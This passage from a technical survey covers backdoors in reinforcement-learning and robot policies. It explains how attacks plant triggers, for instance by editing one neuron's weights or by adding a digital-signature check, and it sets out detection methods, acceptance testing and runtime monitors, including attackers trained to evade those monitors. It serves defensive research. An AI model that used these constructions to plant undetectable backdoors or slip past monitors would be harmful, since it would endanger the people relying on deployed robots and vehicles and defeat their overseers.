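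Yuan and colleagues use another F1 score to measure how closely the resulting pattern matches the real trigger. SHINE scored between 0.997 and 0.998 in three Atari games with triggers planted by TrojDRL, an early attack that adds a small square to the image. In three games between simulated robots, where the trigger is an opponent's movements, it scored between 0.930 and 0.981. Neural Cleanse scored only 0.217 to 0.296 on the Atari games, but two other methods designed for image classifiers scored between 0.853 and 0.962.

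SHINE starts from failures that the trigger caused, so these scores don't show how well it detects backdoored policies. Yuan and colleagues call it a "postmortem" defense. It needs only about 20 failed runs, but an acceptance test may not produce any. In Colorful Memory, collecting 20 triggered failures would take about 4,300 ordinary episodes with the three-square trigger and about 200 million with the nine-square one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the trigger could appear at any step with a probability of at least 10%, so almost every long episode contained it.

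SHINE's results may also be hard to reproduce. Chen and colleagues, in *Plan2Cleanse*, ran its official code on Atari games and exchanged several emails with its first author, but could not reach the published performance. Vyas and colleagues had more success with the same type of attack. A TrojDRL policy for Pong scored 20.9 out of a possible 21 after SHINE had processed it. These findings suggest that SHINE can work but may be sensitive to details of the set-up.

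Vyas and colleagues also tried both methods on the attack that edits a finished network's weights. In Pong, where the worst possible score is −21, the policy still scored −20.4 after SHINE and −19.9 after BIRD. They measured only the return after each defense, so it is unclear whether the methods missed the trigger or found it but failed to remove the backdoor. BIRD may have missed the trigger because this attack involves no training on fake rewards, so the value network probably would not have learned to predict a high return when the trigger is present.

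The weight edit may also be easy to find by inspecting the first layer's weights. In the attack Vyas and colleagues describe, the attacker picks one neuron in that layer and sets all its incoming weights to zero except those from the trigger's pixels. Each trigger pixel is then set to its highest value if its weight is positive and its lowest value otherwise. An inspector could look for a neuron with zero weights from almost the whole image and read the trigger from the signs of the remaining weights. An attacker could presumably disguise the neuron by adding small weights elsewhere, but other parts of the image would then affect the trigger. Neither BIRD nor SHINE performs this check.

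### Looking for poisoned observations

Two older detection methods classify individual observations instead of whole policies, using the network's activations in the layer before the output. Activation clustering sorts the activations into two groups and treats one group as triggered if it is small, which meant under 35% of the total in Gong and colleagues' tests. Spectral signatures ranks observations by how strongly they stand out along the direction where the activations vary most, then removes a fixed number from the top.

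Both methods need a set of observations that includes the trigger. A developer who trained on a poisoned dataset has such a set, but someone who downloaded only the finished policy doesn't.

Gong and colleagues tested both methods on BAFFLE's backdoors. The F1 scores, averaged over the two methods and nine training algorithms, were 0.12 on Hopper, 0.07 on Half-Cheetah, 0.21 on Walker2D and 0.34 on Carla-Lane. Flagging every observation would have given an F1 score of 0.18 if a tenth of them contained the trigger, as in the training data.

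The averages hide large differences between algorithms. In Carla-Lane, activation clustering scored 0 for three algorithms and 1 for another, although all of them trained on the same poisoned data. The averages also include policies that no developer would use. The table compares them with the scores for the policies that had the highest return in ordinary episodes:

| Task | Activation clustering, average of nine policies | Activation clustering, best backdoored policy |
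|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Walker2D | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Carla-Lane | 0.42 | 0.94 |

On two of the four tasks, activation clustering therefore finds most of the poisoned observations when applied to the policy a developer would probably choose. Gong and colleagues suggest that detection is easier in Carla-Lane because the trigger is a white patch that stands out from the pixels around it. This can't be the whole explanation, since activation clustering missed the same patch with three of the algorithms.

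Given this variation, a developer could train policies on the suspect data with several algorithms and check the activations of each, since poisoning that is invisible in one network may be obvious in another. The developer would also need to compare the results with trusted data, because a small cluster can have innocent causes, such as a rare type of road.

Neural Cleanse did worse than activation clustering on BAFFLE, identifying only two of the 36 backdoored policies. Gong and colleagues say this is because the attack has no single target action. BAFFLE teaches the policy to take whichever action is bad in the current state, so no action gets an unusually small patch. The robots' actions are also continuous, so there is no natural list of classes to test.

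*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* is more encouraging about in-distribution triggers. It reports that neuron activation patterns are enough to detect even elusive triggers, and it trains a classifier to do this. However, the classifier detects triggers that are present in the environment, so it can't show whether a policy has a backdoor if the trigger never appears.

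### Learning from known backdoors

A detector can also learn from examples. In the US government program on backdoors, NIST supplied teams with sets of policies in which a known percentage had backdoors, and the teams built detectors that estimate whether a new policy has one. Universal Trojan Signatures, a 2023 method, also trains a classifier on policies labeled clean or backdoored.

Reese and colleagues report that 17 detectors from five teams met the program's threshold in the September 2024 round of Colorful Memory, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.947. On average, these detectors gave a randomly chosen backdoored policy a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one 94.7% of the time. The team averages ranged from 0.923 to 0.981. Ordinary episodes would almost never expose the nine-square trigger, so the network evidently contains clues that don't show up in its behavior during those episodes.

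To estimate how useful such a detector would be to a buyer, suppose that its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for clean and backdoored policies, and that the buyer accepts a 5% false alarm rate. An ROC-AUC of 0.947 then corresponds to detecting about 74% of backdoors. If 1% of policies on offer have a backdoor, a policy that passes has a 0.28% chance of having one, and a flagged policy has a 13% chance. A flag is therefore far from conclusive, but the detector is still more informative than 100 ordinary episodes, which would leave the 1% practically unchanged for the nine-square trigger.

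The average covers only detectors that met the threshold, so it overstates how well a typical attempt would do. The detectors also had training examples from the same environment. A buyer with an unfamiliar task would first have to train clean and backdoored policies for it, and guess which attacks to include. Reese and colleagues also found that detection accuracy tended to be lower for backdoors with a higher attack success rate. An attacker who selects the most reliable of many backdoored policies may therefore get one that is harder to detect.

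### When only the exact trigger works

All these methods look for a trace of the backdoor that exists without the exact trigger. A tester who can only query the policy may have no such trace. Suppose the trigger is equally likely to be any of N patterns, and the policy responds only to an exact match.

Whenever the tester tries a wrong pattern, the policy does exactly what its clean twin would do. The tester learns that this pattern is not the trigger, but nothing about which of the others is. Even a strategy that adapts to every answer therefore amounts to going through a list fixed in advance. The trigger is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so

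$$\Pr(\text{found within } k \text{ queries}) = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad \text{average number of queries} = \frac{N+1}{2}$$

No algorithm can improve on this, because the bound is on the number of queries, not the time spent choosing them. The search takes a computer only minutes for nine wall squares. But a trigger that is a 3 × 3 patch anywhere in an 84 × 84 image, with 256 shades of gray per pixel, has about 3.2 × 10²⁵ possible forms. Finding it would take 50 trillion years on average at 10,000 queries per second.

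BIRD nevertheless detected backdoors triggered by 3 × 3 patches. It could use the value network, but the networks must also have responded to patterns that only resembled the trigger. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues search with queries alone and rely on similar feedback. They acknowledge that their method, like most search methods, may miss low-probability triggers.

A tester who has the weights isn't limited to queries, so the bound doesn't apply. Whether an attacker can hide the trigger then depends on how hard it is to extract information from the network.

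### Backdoors with a mathematical guarantee

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) considered a developer who hires someone else to train a classifier. They proved that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, the trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

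Their first construction protects against testers who can only query the model. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key produces signatures and a public key checks them:

1. The attacker trains a normal classifier and creates a pair of keys.
2. He adds a component that reads one part of the input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid for the message, the model gives the output he wants. Otherwise, it gives the normal classifier's output.
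3. To use the backdoor, he makes slight changes to an input, for example in the least significant digits, so that it contains a valid signature.

The two models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester trying to tell them apart by querying would have to forge a signature without the secret key. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can do this. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

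Someone who inspects the weights might detect this construction, because a component that checks signatures would be suspicious in itself. But the public key doesn't help with forging signatures, so the inspector could know that the backdoor exists and still be unable to produce a trigger.

The second construction cannot be detected even with full access to the weights and the training data, but only for a narrow class of models. These models use random Fourier features, which means they multiply the input by random vectors, take cosines of the results, and train only a final linear layer. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random vectors, which look like ordinary random numbers but have a periodic pattern in one secret direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction shifts the cosines by about half a period, which reverses their signs and flips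 the classification.

Finding the hidden pattern would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem. Cryptographers believe this is hard because an efficient solution would also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that researchers have tried for decades to solve efficiently without success. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random neurons, based on the assumed difficulty of a different statistical problem. Neither proof covers deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, as it does in most policies.

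### Recognizing a trigger when it appears

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier problem than finding a trigger or deciding whether a model has a backdoor. The defender receives a model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger.

They formulate this as a game. The attacker starts with a function from some known class, and a trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary distribution of inputs. The attacker must replace the function with another from the same class that gives a different output on the trigger but the same output on all except a small fraction ε of inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and must say which.

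With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends mainly on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender wins with high probability if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. A rarer trigger therefore helps this defender, even though an ordinary test is less likely to find it.

The reason is easiest to see for functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The defender uses the function he received to label a sample of ordinary inputs, then trains a new model on them. If triggers are rare enough, the sample contains none, so the new model learns only the normal behavior. He then runs both models on the suspicious input and raises an alarm if their outputs differ.

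For small decision trees with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender can look for a planted exception without any learning, by checking how many splits an input passes through before it reaches an answer. An exception that affects very few inputs needs an unusually long path.

For general computer programs of moderate size, however, efficient defense is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs whose outputs match on every input. Researchers have proposed ways to build it, but these are far too slow for practical use.

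The positive results of Christiano and colleagues apply only to random triggers. They don't contradict the undetectability proofs, because Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker chooses inputs that contain valid signatures. The game also excludes an attacker who picks the trigger to suit a weak point in the function.

### What the proofs mean for policies

Neither paper proves anything about reinforcement learning policies specifically. The closest theoretical result among the attacks on policies is Vyas and colleagues' bound for their weight edit, but it covers only the loss of return in ordinary episodes. Provable Defense, a 2022 method, has a guarantee for policies, but it works by filtering observations and, as Chen, Guo and colleagues note, can't determine whether a policy has a backdoor.

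The signature construction should also work for policies, since a policy maps inputs to outputs and an attacker could add the same component to it. The tester could choose start states, control opponents or feed in made-up observations, but these are all ways of querying the network. Finding a trigger efficiently through such queries would again require forging a signature.

The trigger has to be large enough to hold the signature, though, which is typically 512 bits. An 84 × 84 image can hold that many in the lowest bit of each pixel, but camera noise would destroy them, so the attacker would need access to the signal between the camera and the network. With Colorful Memory's six colors, a signature would take up about 200 wall squares, and the policy would have to see and remember all of them correctly. Nine squares are too few for any cryptographic protection because a tester can try every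 combination.

The proofs also assume a more powerful attacker than the one who publishes a poisoned dataset. The signature construction requires control over the finished network, and the second construction requires control over the random numbers used in training. An attacker who supplies only data controls neither, so he must rely on the developer's training algorithm to learn the backdoor from examples. It is very unlikely to learn to verify digital signatures that way.

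Backdoors planted through training have so far left traces, such as BAFFLE's tolerance for noise, the misfires in Colorful Memory and the separate clusters in some networks' activations. Future backdoors may not leave such traces. Activation clustering missed most of BAFFLE's poisoned observations, and an attacker who knows which detector a buyer uses can discard any policy it flags.

A developer who trains on downloaded data is better placed to guard against a backdoor than someone who downloads a finished policy. The developer can inspect the data and chooses the algorithm and the random numbers. The person who downloads a policy may have only the network, and the supplier could have built in a backdoor that no efficient search by queries would find.

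## What an acceptance report can claim, and monitoring after deployment

No set of tests can rule out every backdoor, so a developer who writes up an acceptance test has to state which conclusions the results support. Each result holds only for the kind of test state that produced it:

| Test and result | Claim it supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Average return over ordinary episodes | Typical performance, with a margin of error | Behavior in rare states, and harm that the reward function ignores |
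| n ordinary episodes without a failure | At 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most about 3/n in episodes from the same distribution | The failure rate once an attacker or a new environment changes that distribution |
| Importance sampling estimate | The failure rate in ordinary episodes, if the proposal covers the ways the policy fails | Failures that the proposal made rarer |
| Targeted search that found nothing | No trigger found in a stated space, with a stated number of episodes, by a method that finds a stated share of planted triggers | Triggers outside the space, and triggers unlike the planted ones |
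| Targeted search that found a failure | The policy can fail in this state | How often it will, and whether somebody planted the failure |

The report should also define failure and identify the exact network tested.

### Calibrating a search with planted triggers

To measure how often a search finds a trigger that is really there, the tester can copy the policy, plant a different trigger in each copy, and search every copy with the same settings and number of episodes as the real policy. Whoever runs the searches shouldn't know the triggers. If the search finds all m planted triggers, the 95% lower limit on its success rate is

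$$r_{\min} = 0.05^{1/m}$$

which is 86% for 20 copies.

A tester with the weights can plant a trigger by training a copy of the policy further on poisoned data. A tester without them can wrap the policy in a short program that switches to a second, failing policy when the trigger appears. Guo and Huang call this a hard-coded backdoor and point out that a real attacker could use one too. Both kinds of copy inherit any backdoor the policy already had, so the tester should check that the search found the planted trigger rather than another one.

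The measured rate may not carry over to an attacker's trigger, because the attacker doesn't draw it from the tester's collection. Detection also depends heavily on the type of backdoor, as PolicyCleanse's uneven results in the phone network showed. Guo and Huang used PolicyCleanse to pick out triggered time steps in four robot games. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.62 and 0.79 for trained backdoors but 0.50 to 0.51, no better than guessing, for hard-coded ones. PolicyCleanse wasn't designed to pick out single steps, but the drop is still a reason not to calibrate on only one type. A tester can plant several types and report each success rate separately, though this still leaves out types nobody thought of.

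### A budget of 10,000 episodes

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 episodes and uses 3,000 of them as ordinary episodes. If none fails, the zero-failure bound is 0.1%. The same episodes also give the mean return, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points if the standard deviation is 200 points.

Running the other 7,000 as ordinary episodes would lower the bound to 0.03% and the margin to 4 points. That could be worthwhile if the concern is accidental failures in a large fleet. But it would raise the chance of encountering the nine-square trigger in Colorful Memory only from 0.03% to 0.1%, so the developer uses these episodes for a search instead.

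Calibration has to come out of the same 7,000 episodes, and each copy needs as long a search as the real policy:

| Planted copies | Episodes per search | Lower limit on the success rate if the search finds every planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,000 | 61% |
| 13 | 500 | 79% |
| 27 | 250 | 89% |

More copies give a more precise success rate, but for a shorter search, which will probably find fewer triggers. Suppose the developer chooses 13 copies, and the search finds 12 of the planted triggers but none in the real policy. The lower limit on the success rate is then 68%. The acceptance report could make three claims:

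- The mean return in ordinary episodes is 3,500, give or take 7 points.
- At 95% confidence, the robot falls over in at most 0.1% of ordinary episodes.
- A 500-episode search through an opponent's movements found no trigger. The same search found 12 of 13 triggers of this type planted in copies.

Suppose the developer initially assigned a 1% probability to a backdoor, split equally between triggers in an opponent's movements and all other types. Using the lower limit of 68%, the search reduces the probability of a movement trigger from 0.5% to 0.16%. The probability of other types stays at 0.5%, so the total is still about 0.66%, most of it for triggers the search could not have found. Further episodes would therefore be more useful in a different search space than in a repeat of the same search.

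### Hazards that nobody has listed

Car makers also have to deal with dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. The standard ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) addresses this problem for vehicles that can behave dangerously even when no part is faulty. It defines a "triggering condition" as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates such behavior. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on the highway.

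The standard has separate clauses for known and unknown scenarios. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a developer has to show that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to encounter unknown, unsafe ones. The second requirement resembles a zero-failure bound, and one of the standard's example validation targets is an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behavior. Another ISO standard from 2022, ISO 34502, includes an annex on using constrained random testing to find unknown critical scenarios.

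Putze (2023), in *Towards a Quantitative SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, notes that ISO 21448 contains few binding requirements compared with other standards. The standard doesn't consider exposure (how often the relevant situation arises) when evaluating hazards, and Putze criticizes the lack of a general justification for this simplification. For backdoors, however, ignoring exposure is an advantage, because an attacker can make a rare situation common.

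But planted triggers are largely outside the scope of ISO 21448, which covers weaknesses in AI algorithms and excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO assigns attacks on vehicles to ISO/SAE 21434. A tester who can't tell whether a planted trigger or a weakness in the algorithm caused a failure won't know which standard applies.

The 2022 edition also added a clause on activities after release, and ISO gives monitoring incidents in the field as an example.

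### Removing the trigger from the observation

Defenses that run alongside a deployed policy are active when the trigger appears, so they don't depend on the trigger having appeared in testing. Some can work against a backdoor that no efficient search could find, because the policy's actions must change when the backdoor activates.

Provable Defense, which Bharti and colleagues published in 2022, filters every observation before the policy receives it. The defender collects clean observations and finds the directions u₁ to u_D in which they vary, ordered from most variation to least. The first d directions span what *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) calls the "safe subspace", E. The filter keeps only the part of an observation s that lies in this subspace:

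$$\text{Proj}_E\, s = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i u_i^\top s$$

For example, suppose two sensor readings are always equal in clean data. The filter keeps the direction in which both rise together and discards the direction in which they differ. If a trigger changes the readings from (2, 2) to (3, 1), the filter changes them back to (2, 2).

Projecting observations onto the safe subspace works only if the trigger lies in the directions that the projection discards. The defense also assumes that clean observations vary little along those directions, so that discarding those directions does little harm. The first assumption fails for Colorful Memory, where wall colors vary at random in every ordinary episode, so the safe subspace would probably keep them, including the trigger coloring. Chen and colleagues add that the defense needs clean data and doesn't cover triggers that consist of an opponent's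 movements.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, measured the filter's effect on average return in three Atari games:

| Game | No trigger, unfiltered | No trigger, filtered | Trigger, unfiltered | Trigger, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 33 | 221 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 114 | 429 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 141 | 825 |

The filter prevents much of the trigger's damage but reduces the return in ordinary episodes by 46% to 61%, far more than most backdoors do. These figures come from a paper proposing a competing method. In that paper's comparison of running times, the filter was prepared with only 10 episodes and the competing method with 1,000. If the filter also had only 10 episodes here, more data might have improved its results.

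### Watching the policy's actions

Yu and colleagues' own method, BehaviorGuard, monitors the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions. If p_{t,k} is the probability of action k at step t, and μ_k and σ_k are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs, the drift score is

$$D_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. BehaviorGuard flags a step if its score is higher than 95% of scores in clean runs. After five flagged steps in a row, it starts to intervene. With a probability of one half at each step, it replaces the policy's action with the most common action at that time step in clean runs.

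An extended version also tracks how quickly the distribution of drift scores changes. In three games between simulated robots, it detected 88% to 92% of triggered episodes at a false alarm rate of 1%. Without that addition, it detected only 45% to 52%.

The interventions worked surprisingly well. In Breakout, they raised the triggered return from 33 to 518, above the 445 that the policy earns without a trigger or a monitor. Yu and colleagues attribute such results to "regularization effects", but undoing the trigger's damage can't by itself explain a better score than normal. The replacement actions depend only on the time step, not on the current state. That may be good enough in an Atari game, but a car that repeats what it usually does 40 seconds into a trip could easily cause an accident.

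PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang, looks for unfamiliar combinations of observation and action. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. To score a step before the episode is over, it combines the episode so far with the endings of stored episodes and averages the middle half of the resulting uncertainties. Leaving out a term for errors in fitting the model, the uncertainty is

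$$U = 1 - \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

where **k** lists how similar the step is to a set of reference points, and K contains the similarities among those points.

The average ROC-AUC was 0.856 for triggers in the observation and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's movements. Against the adversarial inception attack, PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false alarms on about 10% of normal steps. At that rate, a clean 200-step episode would produce about 20 false alarms.

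An operator could wait for three alarms within four steps before acting. If alarms were independent, this rule would flag 0.4% of clean four-step windows and 74% of triggered ones at the Pong rates. Real alarms probably come in clusters, so the improvement over acting on a single alarm would be smaller.

Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps have higher average uncertainty, but they assume that these steps lie farther from the reference points than normal ones do. A trigger made of ordinary observations and plausible actions may not satisfy this assumption. The assumption also isn't quite enough to guarantee the result. If two reference points have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, a step with a similarity of 0.85 to both has an uncertainty of 0.24, while a step farther from both, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.55, has a lower uncertainty of 0.21.

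They also tested attackers who knew about the monitor and trained the policy to take harmful actions with low uncertainty scores. The backdoor didn't work when up to 40% of the data was poisoned. Above 40%, it worked, but the policy played worse and the monitor's uncertainty rose. This is encouraging, though it covers only one evasion strategy in two games. Yu and colleagues leave testing BehaviorGuard against attackers who try to evade it to future work.

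### Monitoring robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action policies are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *TMT* (2026) presents a monitor for these policies that needs access to the network's internal activations. The monitor learns from clean runs what the network's input representations look like and how they normally change from one layer to the next. It raises an alarm if either the representations or their changes between layers deviate unusually from those in clean runs.

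*TMT* fitted the monitor to clean runs of three household tasks and tested it on other tasks. The last column counts how often the policy chose a new batch of actions between the trigger's appearance and the alarm:

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | Triggered runs detected | False alarms in clean runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | The robot fails at its task | 100% | 0.57% | 0 |
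| GoBA | The robot pursues the attacker's goal | 83.4% | 8.57% | 0.28 |
| DropVLA | The robot opens its gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 5.68 |

The monitor detected 73.6% of DropVLA attacks, compared with 26% for the next-best detector. However, it selects which pair of layers to track after its first check has caught an attack on a familiar task, so the 73.6% rate applies only once an earlier attack has been detected. The first check alone detected 15.2% of DropVLA attacks on unfamiliar tasks, which better indicates how the monitor would perform if the first attack came during such a task.

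On a real robot arm, the monitor detected every GoBA attack and raised no false alarm in two unfamiliar tasks with 30 runs each. But with 60 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is 4.9%. A much older detector did equally well in this test.

### Untested thresholds and late alarms

All three monitors use clean runs to set their alarm thresholds or learn what is normal. Clean runs let an operator control the false alarm rate, but they don't show how many triggers the monitor will catch. In *TMT*'s DropVLA result, the monitor had a ROC-AUC of 1.000, meaning triggered runs scored higher than clean ones essentially every time, but it missed more than a quarter of the triggered runs because the threshold was too high. STRIP, an older detector, had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on GoBA but caught only 4% of attacks. An operator can use planted triggers to choose a better threshold, but the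 attacker's trigger may still produce lower scores than the planted ones.

Lowering the threshold also produces more false alarms. The fleet of 1,000 delivery robots from earlier makes 100,000 trips a day, so a false alarm rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. If the trigger appears by chance in one trip out of ten million, there would be about 100,000 false alarms for every real one, and the staff might well stop taking the alarms seriously.

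An alarm can also come too late. Guo and Huang observed that backdoored agents usually need at least 7 harmful steps in a row to fail in Atari games and 10 in the robot games, which leaves some time to intervene. BehaviorGuard uses five of those steps before it acts. A car that chooses ten actions per second and drives at 108 km/h travels 15 meters in five steps. Some harm needs only one action. *TMT* gives the example of a robot that suddenly drops a knife, and its average delay is longest for DropVLA, the attack that opens the gripper. In Colorful Memory, the wrong turn comes at the end of an episode of about 8 steps, so a monitor that detected it would have almost no time to stop the agent.

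Even a timely alarm helps only if the system has a safe response. PolicyGuard has no built-in response, and Guo and Huang suggest switching to a safe default action. In ISO 21448, the "minimal risk condition" is the state a vehicle should reach when it can't complete a trip. Stopping may be enough for a delivery robot on a sidewalk, but a car in fast traffic or a robot carrying a patient needs a more careful plan. The backup controller that carries out the plan also needs its own acceptance test, preferably starting from states in the middle of a failure.

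A late alarm can still protect the rest of a fleet if the robot saves its recent observations. The developer can replay them in a simulator, check whether the same pattern causes the failure again, and withdraw the policy from the other robots. This won't help if the attacker triggers all the robots at once.
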